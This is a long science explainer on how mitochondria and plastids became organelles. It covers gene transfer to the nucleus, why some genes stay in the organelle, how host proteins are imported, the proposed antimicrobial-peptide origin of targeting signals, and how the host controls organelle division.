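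Most of those copies would disappear. Each plant has two sets of chromosomes, so a new copy starts as one among two million. If it makes no difference to the plant, its chance of spreading to the whole population is also one in two million, and probably none of the 625 would spread. If it gave the plant a 1 per cent advantage, its chance would be about 2 per cent, and about a dozen would spread. The one-in-a-million figure is only a guess, but the arithmetic suggests that a large population is unlikely to run short of transferred genes. Whether a gene moves permanently depends much more on what happens after it arrives in the nucleus.

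### Why the traffic runs one way

A simple explanation for the lopsided result in yeast is that a cell can lose a mitochondrion without harm but usually dies if its only nucleus breaks open. It may contain hundreds of mitochondria, each with its own DNA. Loose DNA in living cells is therefore more likely to come from organelles than from the nucleus. If this is right, species with many organelles per cell should have more organelle DNA in their chromosomes than species with only one, and Sloan and colleagues report that they do.

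In 1998 Ford Doolittle argued that this imbalance could move genes to the nucleus even if neither side gained anything. DNA keeps arriving in the nucleus, and now and then an arriving gene becomes active and does the same job as one the cell already has. Sooner or later a mutation destroys one of the two. If it destroys the older gene, the new one replaces it, and the change is almost impossible to reverse because so little DNA travels the other way. Doolittle called this a gene-transfer ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. It can also explain why the nucleus contains bacterial genes for jobs unrelated to the organelle.

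Genes rarely move the other way, from the nucleus to an organelle. Butenko and colleagues accept cases in plants and corals, although Veeraragavan and colleagues think a virus probably brought in the coral gene.

Many biologists have looked for a stronger reason than chance for genes to move to the nucleus, and the usual candidate is the accumulation of harmful mutations in the organelle. The geneticist Hermann Muller described how this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex. If the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations all happen to die without offspring, the population can't recreate their genome, because without sex it can't combine the undamaged parts of two genomes. The next-best group is now the best, and it can disappear in the same way. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. It differs from Doolittle's ratchet, which concerns the movement of genes rather than their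 decay.

Muller's ratchet turns faster in small populations. If each individual acquires U new harmful mutations per generation on average, and each mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction s, then the number of individuals free of such mutations settles at about

N × e^(−U/s)

where N is the population size. With U at 0.1 and s at 0.02, a population of 10,000 has about 67 undamaged members, which is enough to last for some time. A population of 1,000 has about 7, and bad luck can easily wipe them out. Bacteria that pass from host to offspring in small numbers, without exchanging DNA with other bacteria, are in this position. A gene that moves to the nucleus of a sexual host escapes it, because sex reshuffles the nuclear genes in every generation.

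This account probably explains less than it appears to. Veeraragavan and colleagues note that, except in most animals, mitochondrial genomes commonly recombine, or exchange stretches of DNA, which slows or stops the ratchet. Many plants have very low mutation rates in their mitochondria, yet flowering plants are still moving mitochondrial genes to the nucleus. Animal mitochondrial DNA mutates quickly and rarely recombines, but it has kept almost the same 13 protein-coding genes for hundreds of millions of years.

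Butenko and colleagues also object in principle that slower decay gives no immediate advantage to an individual with working copies of a gene in both the organelle and the nucleus. It can only affect which copy survives in the long run, over a million years or so. The benefit they do accept is that moving a gene to the nucleus saves energy, since a cell has to maintain many copies of an organelle gene but only one or two of a nuclear gene.

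Sloan and colleagues conclude that biologists can't yet rule out that most gene transfers happened without any benefit. The host may have ended up with the bacterium's genes simply because bacteria kept bursting inside it. This matters for the argument from dependence, because people tend to picture the host taking the genes in order to control the bacterium.

### Why some genes stayed

Most mitochondria and plastids have kept a small set of genes, even though genes keep moving to the nucleus and almost never return. The same kinds of genes tend to remain in both. They mainly encode the central parts of the machinery for respiration or photosynthesis, along with parts of the ribosomes that build those proteins.

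One explanation for why some genes stayed behind is that their proteins are very hard to deliver to the mitochondrion. The central respiratory proteins sit inside a membrane and are strongly hydrophobic (water-repelling). When the cell builds such a protein outside the mitochondrion, its sorting machinery tends to send it to the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes elsewhere in the cell. In experiments on human mitochondrial genes, the proteins ended up there, except for the least hydrophobic one. A protein that does reach the mitochondrion may get stuck on the way in.

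Deliberate attempts to move genes support this. According to Butenko and colleagues, two relocated genes have sometimes rescued human cells with faulty mitochondria, while six others have failed. In yeast, two genes worked as they were and two more worked after researchers made their proteins less hydrophobic, but every rescued strain still had some defect. Every gene that moved successfully in these experiments has also moved naturally in some other species.

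The difficulty of delivering proteins can't be the whole explanation. Many mitochondria still have genes for water-soluble ribosomal proteins, and several parasites have moved even the genes for very hydrophobic proteins to the nucleus. Those parasites probably need little from their respiratory machinery, so a poor supply of these proteins may do them less harm.

The biochemist John Allen argues that certain genes stay because the organelle needs them inside it. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along a chain of protein complexes. If one complex is in short supply, electrons back up behind it and can react with oxygen to form damaging molecules. An organelle with its own gene for the missing part can make more when it runs short. If the gene were in the nucleus, the cell would have to send the part to hundreds of organelles, most of which do not need it. Allen calls this idea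 co-location for redox regulation, or CoRR, where "redox" refers to the gain and loss of electrons.

CoRR predicts that an organelle adjusts its genes' activity to the state of its electron chain. Chloroplasts do this, and researchers have identified one of the sensors. The evidence from mitochondria is much weaker. Chemicals that change the balance of electrons affect protein production there, but nobody has found a control system widespread among eukaryotes. Butenko and colleagues consider a looser version possible, in which different lineages evolved different controls. That version is difficult to refute without finding a mitochondrion that still respires but has no DNA. CoRR also does not explain why many mitochondria keep genes with no direct role in moving electrons.

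Differences in genetic code hinder the transfer of genes to the nucleus only in some lineages. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each group of three stands for an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. One group that marks the end of a protein in nuclear genes stands for an amino acid in human mitochondria, so a human mitochondrial gene that moved to the nucleus would tend to produce a shortened protein. This may help explain why animals stopped transferring genes, but it doesn't explain why plant mitochondria, which use the standard code, have kept more genes than animal mitochondria.

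Importing proteins also takes energy. Keeping a gene in the nucleus instead of in many organelles saves the cell a fixed amount, but the energy spent on import grows with the number of protein molecules. Moving a gene should therefore save energy when the organelle needs only a little of the protein, and may waste energy when it needs a lot. Steven Kelly tested this in 2021 by looking at how active the corresponding genes are in a free-living relative of mitochondria. On average, the genes that eukaryotes lost altogether were the least active, those that moved to the nucleus were in the middle, and those that stayed were the most active. Kelly's analysis also suggests that, for most genes, the move saves more energy than import uses.

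A recent experiment on plastid genes shows how much the amount of protein matters. *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue* describes moving two genes to the nucleus in *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga. All 15 green plants and algae that the study compared still have both genes in the chloroplast. After the move, *atpB* produced about 10 per cent of the normal amount of its protein, and the alga recovered much of its ability to live by photosynthesis. The other gene, *rbcL*, encodes part of Rubisco, an enzyme that captures carbon dioxide and that plants need in enormous quantities. It produced less than 6 per cent of the normal amount, and the alga grew slightly in air enriched with carbon dioxide but not at all in ordinary air. An unmodified alga would soon have outcompeted either of the modified ones.

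### Testing the explanations across species

Iain Johnston, Konstantinos Giannakis and colleagues compared the explanations using thousands of mitochondrial genomes. They listed many features of each gene and its protein, without favouring a hypothesis in advance, and used a statistical procedure to select the combination that best predicted which genes stay. They then tested that combination on genes they had not used to select it.

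According to Veeraragavan and colleagues, a protein's hydrophobicity strongly predicted whether its gene stayed in the organelle. So did its position within its complex, with genes for proteins closer to the centre more likely to stay. The central parts usually go in first when the cell assembles a complex, so an organelle that makes them itself can control how many complexes it builds, which is roughly what CoRR requires. Each feature improved the prediction even with the others included, so the data support both explanations.

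Two other predictors are harder to interpret. Genes rich in the DNA letters G and C tended to stay, possibly because such DNA is more stable. The other predictor is how readily the encoded amino acids give up a proton, and the team has offered only a very tentative explanation for it.

The model also works beyond mitochondria. In *The nitroplast and its relatives support a universal model of features predicting*, Johnston found that a version fitted to mitochondria predicts which genes plastids keep, and vice versa. The rank correlation is about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. That is good for organelles descended from very different bacteria, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Johnston then checked hydrophobicity and the proton measure in four much younger partnerships. All eight comparisons with free-living relatives went the way the model predicted. The probability of this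 happening by chance is 1 in 256, or 1 in 64 if two closely related partnerships count as one.

These features help explain why some genes stay more often than others, but not why some species have kept many more genes than others. To explain that difference, Johnston's group modelled a cell whose need for organelle machinery varies with its surroundings. Genes in the organelle respond faster but mutate more. In the model, genes did better in the organelle when demand was high and changeable, and better in the nucleus when it was low and steady. Veeraragavan and colleagues compared gene counts with how species live and report that the results support this.

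Several groups of photosynthetic algae are exceptions. They have very few mitochondrial genes left, although the daily cycle of light and dark should make their energy demand vary a lot. *Blastocystis*, a gut parasite that lives without oxygen, is also an exception because it has more mitochondrial genes than animals do.

### Bursts of transfer

Butenko and colleagues think that history explains much of the difference between species. Transfers seem to come in bursts separated by very long quiet periods. In the 86 species they compared, the gene *atp1* had moved to the nucleus at least 16 separate times and some others fewer than six times, while one had never moved. When one of the rarely transferred genes did move, others tended to follow.

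The "burst-upon-drift" model assumes that a new nuclear copy usually works slightly worse than the original, as the defects in the yeast experiments suggest. Selection is effective enough to keep the original in a large population, but chance can outweigh selection in a very small one. A disadvantage of 0.1 per cent would almost certainly eliminate the nuclear copy in a population of a million, but would make little difference in a population of a hundred. If the mitochondrial mutation rate is also high while the population is small, mutations keep disabling the original copy, and individuals with only the inferior nuclear copy sometimes take over by chance. Several genes can move to the nucleus in the same period. Once the population recovers, selection improves the nuclear copies, and the genes can no longer return to the mitochondria.

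This would explain why closely related lineages can differ greatly and why today's mutation rates predict so little. It also fits the earlier calculation that transferred genes arrived constantly but almost never spread. The explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure the population sizes and mutation rates of lineages that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Butenko and colleagues also acknowledge that a gradual decline could look like bursts if the species that would have shown the intermediate stages are extinct or undiscovered.

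In this model, the host gained control of some of the bacterium's genes at times when the host population was struggling, and this left the host slightly worse off at first.

### Organelles with no DNA

Some mitochondria have lost all their DNA. Most belong to single-celled parasites that live without oxygen, such as *Giardia* and *Trichomonas*. In many species, the last protein-coding genes in the mitochondrion all serve respiration, so once a lineage stops respiring, the remaining genome can decay. The organelle usually persists, probably because the cell still needs the iron–sulphur clusters it makes. A parasitic animal related to jellyfish also seems to have mitochondria without DNA.

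The best test of CoRR would be a mitochondrion that uses oxygen in the ordinary way but has no genes of its own. In 2019 researchers reported one in *Amoebophrya*, a single-celled marine parasite. Others have since disputed the finding, and Butenko and colleagues think the missing genome is probably an artefact. If so, every known mitochondrion that respires with oxygen has kept some DNA. *Nyctotherus ovalis*, a single-celled organism that lives without oxygen, has kept mitochondrial DNA too, but it has also kept part of its electron transport chain. CoRR would predict that the DNA persists where part of the chain does, but so would the delivery explanation, since the chain's proteins are among the hardest to import.

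Plastids lose their DNA less readily. Most parasitic plants still have plastid DNA even though they no longer photosynthesise, probably because a few of the remaining genes serve other essential pathways. These genes differ from plant to plant, and none is present in all of them. Sloan and colleagues mention a parasitic alga and one flowering plant as the first likely cases of a plastid losing its whole genome.

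### Do the remaining genes give the organelle leverage?

A human cell can't respire without the 13 proteins that its mitochondria encode, but the genes for them don give the mitochondria bargaining power over the cell. For that, mitochondria would have to be able to withhold the proteins, or make more or less of them depending on how the cell treated the mitochondria. They can't do this independently, because they rely on nuclear genes even to copy and read their own DNA.

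The pattern of which genes remain also looks like the result of technical obstacles to moving them. How strongly a protein repels water, where it sits in its complex and how much of it the cell needs all help predict whether its gene stays. None of these has any obvious connection with resisting the host. Even if CoRR is right that local genes let each mitochondrion adjust its own machinery, this keeps the cell supplied with energy, so selection on the host would favour leaving the genes where they are. Keeping more genes has not made the mitochondria of *Andalucia* independent, since they still need hundreds of nuclear genes. The organelles of *Giardia* have no DNA left, but they survive because their host needs them.

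The remaining genes still matter because organelle DNA can mutate, and a mutant copy can become more common inside a cell even if it harms the host. This doesn't give the organelle any leverage over the host, but the host does need to keep such mutants in check.

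## How do the host's proteins get into the former bacterium?

A gene that moves to the nucleus can take over from the organelle's copy only if its protein gets into the organelle. According to *A selectivity filter in Tim17 mediates intramitochondrial protein sorting*, yeast mitochondria contain about 1,000 different proteins and human mitochondria about 1,500. Chen, Lurie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Topogenic sequence recognition at TIM complexes revealed by a stendomycin-bound structure* that about 99 per cent of mitochondrial proteins are made in the cytoplasm by the host's ribosomes. Nearly all of these must cross at least one membrane that once separated a bacterium from its surroundings.

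### Why bacterial export machines were no use

The bacteria that became mitochondria and plastids had two membranes with a narrow space between them. Sørensen and colleagues describe three main machines that such bacteria use to move proteins outwards. Sec threads unfolded proteins through the inner membrane or inserts them into it, Tat carries folded proteins across it, and BAM inserts barrel-shaped proteins into the outer membrane. All three pick up proteins from the inner side of their membrane, so they cannot simply run backwards to bring in a protein from outside. Bacteria generally have no other machine for importing proteins.

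Mitochondria still use part of this export route in its original direction. In a bacterium, a barrel protein passes through Sec into the space between the membranes, and BAM then inserts it into the outer membrane from the inside. The host makes the mitochondrion's barrel proteins in the cytoplasm, outside both membranes. *Building Better Barrels* explains that these proteins first cross the outer membrane into the space between the two. The mitochondrion needed a new gate for this step. A descendant of BAM's central protein then inserts them into the outer membrane from the inside, as in a bacterium.

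### From the ribosome to the inside of a mitochondrion

One imported protein is the beta subunit of ATP synthase, the enzyme that produces ATP in mitochondria. Its gene is in the nucleus, and a ribosome in the cytoplasm builds the protein, starting with the targeting signal. The signal typically coils into a helix with positive charges on one face and water-repelling parts on the other. According to *The role of the nucleus in the control of mitochondrial precursor proteins*, about 60 per cent of imported mitochondrial proteins start with a signal that an enzyme later removes. The others have signals elsewhere in the chain.

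Helper proteins called chaperones keep the new protein largely unfolded, because it would not fit through the gate if folded. *Co‐translational protein targeting to mitochondria in the context of co‐translational protein maturation* (Kvasov and Bykov, 2026) reviews growing evidence that ribosomes build some mitochondrial proteins beside the organelle, which may link their production directly to import.

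Proteins cross the outer membrane through the TOM complex (translocase of the outer membrane). Two of its parts, Tom20 and Tom22, recognise the signal, and the protein threads through a barrel-shaped channel, Tom40. A receptor called Tim50 then passes the front end to TIM23, one of two gates in the inner membrane. For a while, the protein stretches through both TOM and TIM23.

Two sources of energy pull the protein through the inner membrane. Respiration pumps protons out of the mitochondrion's interior, which leaves the inside negatively charged and draws the protein's positively charged signal inwards. A motor on the inner side then uses ATP to pull in the rest of the protein. An enzyme cuts off the signal, and the protein folds and joins an ATP synthase.

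*Central role of Tim17 in mitochondrial presequence protein translocation* presents evidence that proteins cross the inner membrane by sliding along a groove in the protein Tim17. One side of the groove is open to the membrane's fats. Biologists had long thought that proteins crossed through a water-filled channel formed by Tim23, a neighbouring part of the gate. Chen and colleagues found that stendomycin, a bacterial compound that blocks import, plugs the Tim17 groove in the form of a short helix, probably much as a targeting signal sits there.

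The second inner gate, TIM22, inserts proteins that cross the membrane several times and have no removable signal. Tom70, another receptor on the TOM complex, recognises many of them, and small chaperones carry them across the space between the two membranes. TIM22 has a groove like Tim17's. When Chen and colleagues replaced 14 amino acids in the groove with those from Tim17, yeast grew normally on glucose but poorly on glycerol, which yeast can use only if its mitochondria work well. The two gates therefore work in similar ways, and one ancestral protein could plausibly have given rise to both.

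Plastids have an outer gate called TOC and an inner gate called TIC, which join into one large complex. Their targeting signals tend to be longer than those of mitochondria. *Converting antimicrobial into targeting peptides reveals key features governing protein import* (Caspari, Garrido and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of 49 amino acids for chloroplast signals and 37 for mitochondrial ones in the green alga *Chlamydomonas*. Chloroplast signals also have loose, unfolded stretches around the helix. The team suggests that because no voltage pulls the signal into a chloroplast, it must be long enough to reach through both gates to the motor inside.

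### Where the parts came from

The machinery that imports the host's proteins combines old bacterial parts, parts that arose in eukaryotes and parts of unknown origin. The table draws on Sørensen and colleagues and on Gross and Bhattacharya's *Endosymbiont or host* (2011).

| Part | Job | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sam50 | Inserts barrel proteins into the mitochondrion's outer membrane | The bacterium |
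| Tim44 | Part of the motor at TIM23 | The bacterium |
| Tom40 | Channel of TOM | Shares an ancestor with the mitochondrion's main pore for small molecules; no earlier source traced |
| Tom20, Tom22 | Receptors of TOM | Probably arose in eukaryotes |
| Tim17, Tim22, Tim23 | Core of the inner gates | Known only from eukaryotes; ancestor untraced |
| Toc75 | Part of the TOC channel | The cyanobacterium |
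| Toc159 | Part of the TOC channel | Probably arose in eukaryotes |
| Tic20 | Probably part of the TIC channel | Related to cyanobacterial proteins of unknown function |

In 1999 researchers proposed that Tim17 and its relatives descend from a bacterial amino-acid transporter, based on a stretch of just 52 positions in five proteins. Žárský and Doležal (2016), in *Evolution of the Tim17 protein family*, searched the protein sets of 5,631 organisms and found no support for this. Some bacterial proteins looked similar, but the resemblance mostly disappeared when Žárský and Doležal ignored one short, repeated pattern. This does not prove that the family originated in the host, because a bacterial gene could have changed too much to be recognized.

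The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had Tim17, Tim22 and Tim23, so the inner gates are at least that old. Kay and colleagues date duplications in two gene families involved in the import motor to 2.24–1.99 and 2.22–2.00 billion years ago. If those dates are right, the motor may have begun to evolve its modern form a few hundred million years before that ancestor lived.

It is less clear whether import began in the host's genome or the bacterium's. Gross and Bhattacharya argue that the host's genome drove it. Bacteria confined to a host lose genes and rarely gain useful new ones, so a host that relied on a deteriorating bacterium would have benefited from supplying the failing parts. Its proteins could have reached the outer membrane first, then places further inside. Caspari and Lafontaine (2021) argue in *The role of antimicrobial peptides in the evolution of endosymbiotic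 protein import* that import evolved within the bacterium, because most of the pores and the signal-cutting enzymes seem to have arisen there.

The ancestry of the parts cannot settle this, because a bacterial gene could have moved to the nucleus, duplicated there and only then taken on a role in import. Gross and Bhattacharya point out that the nucleus now encodes all the parts of the gates, but that doesn't show where the genes were when they first took on this role. They accept that Tom40 and Toc75 may have evolved in the bacteria's own genomes.

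### From weapon to address label

In 2016 the biologist Francis-André Wollman proposed that targeting signals descend from antimicrobial peptides, short protein chains that many organisms make to kill microbes, often by damaging their membranes. Some bacteria, such as *Haemophilus influenzae*, defend themselves by taking the peptides in and cutting them up.

Suppose the host attacked the bacterium inside it with such a peptide, and the bacterium had this defence. If a piece of bacterial DNA then landed in the host's chromosomes just behind the peptide's gene, the host would have made one long chain, with the peptide in front and a bacterial protein behind. The bacterium would have taken in the whole chain and destroyed the peptide, leaving the protein inside, where it could work. A single lucky insertion could therefore have given a transferred gene the promoter and targeting signal it usually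 lacks.

Garrido, Caspari, Wollman and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Evidence Supporting an Antimicrobial Origin of Targeting Peptides to Endosymbiotic Organelles*. The sequences were too short and varied to build a family tree, so the team compared their chemical properties, such as charge and how strongly they repel water. Nearly all of the 433 targeting signals and about two-thirds of the 686 antimicrobial peptides fell into the same cluster. Most signals for other destinations fell into a second cluster.

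The team then attached five of the antimicrobial peptides to a fluorescent protein in *Chlamydomonas*. Each construct also included a short piece of a natural chloroplast signal, with the site where the enzyme cuts. Three peptides took the protein to the chloroplast and two took it to mitochondria. The short piece did not take the protein to either organelle alone or with either of two random peptides. The team isolated organelles from two of the strains and confirmed that a significant share of the protein was inside, although some was stuck to the outer membrane.

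In the reverse experiment, five natural targeting signals stopped the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* from growing. One of them takes the beta subunit of ATP synthase into the mitochondria of a bread mould. The signals were weaker than magainin II, a well-known antimicrobial peptide, but two control peptides had no effect.

Caspari and colleagues extended the work to 13 antimicrobial peptides. With nothing added, one took the fluorescent protein to mitochondria and another did so partially. Antimicrobial peptides are rich in the amino acid lysine, whereas targeting signals are rich in arginine, which is also positively charged. The team replaced lysine with arginine across many constructs. The swap enabled or improved delivery to mitochondria in 8 cases and to chloroplasts in 15, and reduced or abolished delivery in only 3. It also made all three peptides that they tested on bacteria less deadly.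 If targeting signals did begin as antimicrobial peptides, the same change could have made them both safer and more accurate.

These experiments show that the two kinds of peptide can perform each other's functions, but not that one descends from the other. Garrido and colleagues chose their five peptides for their resemblance to targeting signals. Many unrelated sequences also work as targeting signals in modern mitochondria, including about 3 to 5 per cent of fragments taken at random from genomes. If a random peptide has a 5 per cent chance of working, two will both fail about 90 per cent of the time, so the two random controls are weak evidence. Prediction software gives a better comparison. It predicted that 23 per cent of the antimicrobial peptides would reach an organelle, compared with 9 per cent of random ones.

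The chloroplast results are especially hard to interpret. When Caspari and colleagues added both ends of a natural chloroplast signal, 22 of 26 constructs reached the chloroplast at least partly. But the two ends also worked to some extent with a neutral filler between them, or with nothing between them.

Signals and antimicrobial peptides may also have evolved to look alike because both must interact with membranes. Garrido and colleagues reply that other antimicrobial peptides, and signals for other destinations, have different properties, so neither job requires this particular form. That makes convergence less likely but does not rule it out. Both studies also used modern organelles with modern gates, and neither tested whether a bacterium's defence can take in a peptide with a whole protein attached. This gap is more serious because the hypothesis depends most on that step.

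The main alternative to the antimicrobial hypothesis is that targeting signals arose from random sequences. This is easy to believe once there is an import system that accepts many different sequences, and Caspari and Lafontaine agree that many later signals may have arisen that way. But it does not explain where the first import system came from or why the organelle destroys the signals. The antimicrobial hypothesis offers an explanation for both. Ball and colleagues note that two of the four enzymes thought to have handled early signals have bacterial ancestry consistent with it.

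If the hypothesis is right, the bacterium's defence against the host became the route by which the host's genes gained control of it. But the two were not necessarily enemies, since some hosts use low doses of similar peptides to restrain bacteria that help them.

### The carrier that exports ATP

A free-living bacterium uses the ATP it makes and gains nothing by giving it away. A host can use ATP made inside a bacterium only if something transports it out. In mitochondria, the ADP/ATP carrier does this. It is a protein in the inner membrane that swaps one ATP from inside for one ADP, the spent form, from outside. ATP has one more negative charge than ADP, so each swap moves a negative charge out of the negatively charged interior. The voltage that respiration creates therefore drives ATP out towards the host.

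The nucleus encodes the carrier, and TIM22 inserts it. Gross and Bhattacharya describe the carrier's family as new proteins that evolved in the host's chromosomes. Plastids use different transporters, but most of those in their inner membrane also come from the host, through duplicated genes for its own transporters. Host-derived proteins thus came to regulate much of what enters and leaves both organelles.

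This is why some biologists, including Thomas Cavalier-Smith, have treated the insertion of such carriers as the point when the host began to draw energy from the symbiont. *Independent accretion of TIM22 complex subunits in the animal and fungal lineages* similarly gives the carriers as an example of how the host domesticated the symbiont's metabolism. A respiring bacterium with this carrier in its membrane could not easily have stopped its ATP from passing to the host.

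But the carrier was probably not the first host protein to enter. Gross and Bhattacharya argue that a nuclear gene for an inner-membrane carrier would have been useless until host proteins could cross the outer membrane. The supply of ATP therefore probably began after some form of protein import, and cannot explain why the two cells first came together.

### Does protein import make an organelle?

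In 1985 Cavalier-Smith and John Lee proposed that an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when some of its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and the proteins they encode return to the endosymbiont. Gruber reports that biologists widely accepted this test. It clearly separated mitochondria and plastids from other endosymbionts, which biologists assumed took in food molecules but not proteins.

The pea aphid meets only half of the test. One of its proteins enters *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in the aphid's cells, but the gene for that protein, now in the aphid's nuclear genome, came from a bacterium of a different class, an alphaproteobacterium. This case led the biologists John McCutcheon and Patrick Keeling to ask whether there is any real distinction between endosymbionts and organelles. Sørensen and colleagues review other possible cases in weevils, mealybugs, legumes and some single-celled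 parasites, often with only one or a few candidate proteins, and conclude that protein import is more common than most biologists realise.

Gene counts do not separate organelles from endosymbionts any better. *Nasuia*, a bacterium that supplies amino acids to sap-feeding insects, has 137 protein-coding genes, fewer than some plastids have, yet biologists usually class it as an endosymbiont. Bacteria with such small genomes often lack genes for building their own membranes, so they probably receive proteins from the host too, but researchers have not checked most of them for host proteins.

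Eva Nowack, one of Sørensen's co-authors, would instead call an endosymbiont an organelle once it needs imported proteins to survive and multiply, provided that it also benefits the host and passes to the host's offspring. An endosymbiont that receives only nutrients could in theory live outside its host if someone supplied those nutrients, but one that has lost essential genes and relies on the host's proteins could not. Two much younger compartments, in the amoeba *Paulinella* and in a marine alga, import hundreds of proteins that make up for lost genes, and Sørensen and colleagues count both as organelles.

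Nowack also thinks that hosts may start sending proteins into the endosymbiont early in the relationship. Many imported proteins never belonged to the endosymbiont, so hosts may first have sent proteins in to control it, including some that affect its division. The endosymbiont could lose essential genes only after that, when the host could supply replacement proteins. If this also happened with mitochondria, the argument from dependence has part of the order backwards. The bacterium may already have relied on its host for food, but the host would have begun to control it before the bacterium needed the host's proteins.

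## How does the host control when the symbiont divides?

A host can send many proteins into a bacterium and still have little control over how many bacteria it carries. Hosts can limit bacterial numbers by setting how fast the bacteria divide, confining them to particular places, or killing them. A host that can do one of these may be unable to do the others. An immune system can kill bacteria without changing how fast the survivors divide, and bacteria confined to one organ may still multiply until they damage it.

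### How a free bacterium divides

Most bacteria divide using FtsZ, a relative of the protein tubulin in the eukaryotic cytoskeleton. FtsZ molecules link into filaments that form a ring just inside the cell's inner membrane, usually halfway along the cell. Maurya (2025), in *Unraveling host-derived molecular mechanisms for interacting with a bacterial endosymbiont*, describes the steps that follow. Two proteins, FtsA and ZipA, fasten the ring to the membrane. Other proteins then arrive in a fixed order, including FtsW and FtsI, which build a new wall across the cell. Other enzymes split this wall so the two daughter cells can separate.

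A free-living bacterium has its own genes for all of these proteins, and its growth largely determines when it divides. "Fts" stands for "filamenting temperature-sensitive", after mutants of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that stop dividing at warmer temperatures but keep growing, and so form long threads. Similar threads inside a host are a sign that a bacterium is still growing but cannot divide.

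### Host rings around mitochondria and plastids

According to *The cellular machineries responsible for the division of endosymbiotic organelles*, new mitochondria and plastids form only when existing ones divide, so a host that controls division also controls whether an organelle has descendants.

Plastids still use FtsZ, but its genes are now in the nucleus and the plastid has to import the protein. An FtsZ ring forms inside the plastid's inner membrane, and a second ring forms around the outside, in the host's cytoplasm. The outer ring is made of a dynamin, a type of protein that assembles around a membrane and squeezes it using energy from GTP, a relative of ATP. In plants, the inner ring determines where the outer one forms. FtsZ binds to the protein ARC6 in the inner membrane, ARC6 binds to PDV2 in the outer membrane, and PDV2 binds to the dynamin. The two rings then tighten together,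 along with further rings of fine filaments.

The mitochondria of some single-celled eukaryotes also have FtsZ, but those of animals and fungi have lost it. Animal and fungal mitochondria divide with a dynamin, which other host proteins recruit to the outside of the outer membrane. The host's endoplasmic reticulum and cytoskeleton help to narrow the mitochondrion before it splits. Eukaryotes also use dynamins to pinch small bubbles off their own membranes, and one ancestral protein probably did this as well as dividing mitochondria.

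### When the host has to wait

*Cyanidioschyzon merolae*, a red alga from hot springs, has one chloroplast and one mitochondrion. If the cell divided before its chloroplast did, one daughter would have no chloroplast. The cell prevents this in two ways. It makes the chloroplast's division proteins, which nuclear genes encode, only during S phase, when it copies its nuclear DNA. This limits when the chloroplast can start dividing. The cell also does not separate its chromosomes until the chloroplast has started to divide.

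Sumiya, Fujiwara and colleagues, in *Chloroplast division checkpoint in eukaryotic algae*, demonstrated the second mechanism by blocking chloroplast division at different points. They first made the alga overproduce an FtsZ protein, which kept the chloroplast's division machinery from forming. The cells stopped in prophase, when chromosomes condense, and did not reach metaphase, when chromosomes line up to separate. Levels of cyclin B, a protein that helps drive the cell into division, did not rise as they normally would. When the team blocked division later, after the chloroplast had begun to narrow, the cells went ahead even though the chloroplast could not finish dividing, so the checkpoint depends on chloroplast division starting, not finishing.

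The National Institute of Genetics' *Mechanism for synchronization of the chloroplast division with the eukaryotic cell cycle* (2016) reports similar behaviour in *Cyanophora paradoxa*, from another main branch of algae, the glaucophytes. It suggests that the checkpoint helped ancient algae keep their chloroplasts permanently. That is plausible, but two species are a small sample, and the checkpoint could have evolved more than once. According to *Insights into the Mechanisms of Chloroplast Division*, the underlying mechanism is still unclear.

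The need for a checkpoint falls quickly as the number of chloroplasts rises. If each of n chloroplasts went to either daughter at random, the chance that one daughter would get none is

2 × (1/2)^n

If each chloroplast goes at random to one of two daughter cells, the chance that one daughter gets none is 100% when the parent has one chloroplast, 1 in 8 when it has four, and about one in a million when it has 21. In *Coordination mechanism of cell and cyanelle division in the glaucophyte alga Cyanophora sudae*, Sumiya found that some cells of an alga with four plastids ended up with eight when a drug held them in S phase. This fits the idea that the nucleus supplies the division proteins during S phase.

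The checkpoint restrains the host, so a chloroplast that failed to divide could hold up the whole cell. But this gives the chloroplast very little control over the host, because nuclear genes encode the proteins that must assemble before the cell can proceed.

### Counting and destroying mitochondria

Organelle division and the copying of organelle DNA are separate processes. In the alga *Cyanidioschyzon*, the mitochondrial DNA has doubled by about the time the cell divides. *Enzymes involved in organellar DNA replication in photosynthetic eukaryotes* reports that the chloroplast DNA instead increases gradually throughout the cell cycle, even after the cell has divided. So the alga times the division of its chloroplast much more tightly than the copying of chloroplast DNA.

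Animal mitochondria constantly fuse and split, so their number is a poor guide to how much DNA they contain. A human egg typically has more than 100,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA, while a mature red blood cell has none. Nuclear genes encode the enzymes that copy this DNA, as well as TFAM, a protein that packages the DNA and helps start the copying. Mouse embryos without TFAM lose their mitochondrial DNA and die. Mice with only one working copy of the *TFAM* gene have less mitochondrial DNA than usual, and mice that make extra TFAM have more. The host can therefore raise or lower the total by changing the amount of TFAM, but this does not determine which copies multiply.

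Cells can also destroy their mitochondria through a process called mitophagy. The cell wraps a mitochondrion in membrane and delivers it to a lysosome, a compartment full of digestive enzymes. In the best-understood form, protein import tests the mitochondrion's health. A healthy mitochondrion uses the voltage across its inner membrane to draw a protein called PINK1 into its import gates. Enzymes cut PINK1 there, and the cell breaks down what is left. If the voltage collapses, PINK1 builds up on the mitochondrion's surface and activates another protein, Parkin. Parkin helps cover the surface with small protein tags, which attract the machinery that wraps up the mitochondrion.

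Inherited faults in the gene for either protein can cause early-onset Parkinson's disease, so this pathway probably matters in people. But much of the evidence for how it works comes from cultured cells in which researchers had disabled the mitochondria with chemicals. Mice without PINK1 still carry out most of their ordinary mitophagy, so other triggers must exist. Cells can also destroy healthy mitochondria. In mammals, for example, maturing red blood cells get rid of all their mitochondria.

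### *Angomonas* and its single bacterium

In *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled parasite of insects, host control is at an intermediate stage. Each cell contains one peanut-shaped bacterium, whose ancestor entered the lineage 40 to 120 million years ago. The bacterium supplies its host with amino acids, building blocks for DNA and RNA, and haem, an iron-containing molecule that many proteins need.

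Motta, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2010) used microscopes and three-dimensional reconstructions to work out the order of division. Their paper, *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division with the Host Cell Nucleus*, uses an older name for the species. The bacterium divides first, and the nucleus divides last, just before the cell splits. Each daughter cell gets one bacterium.

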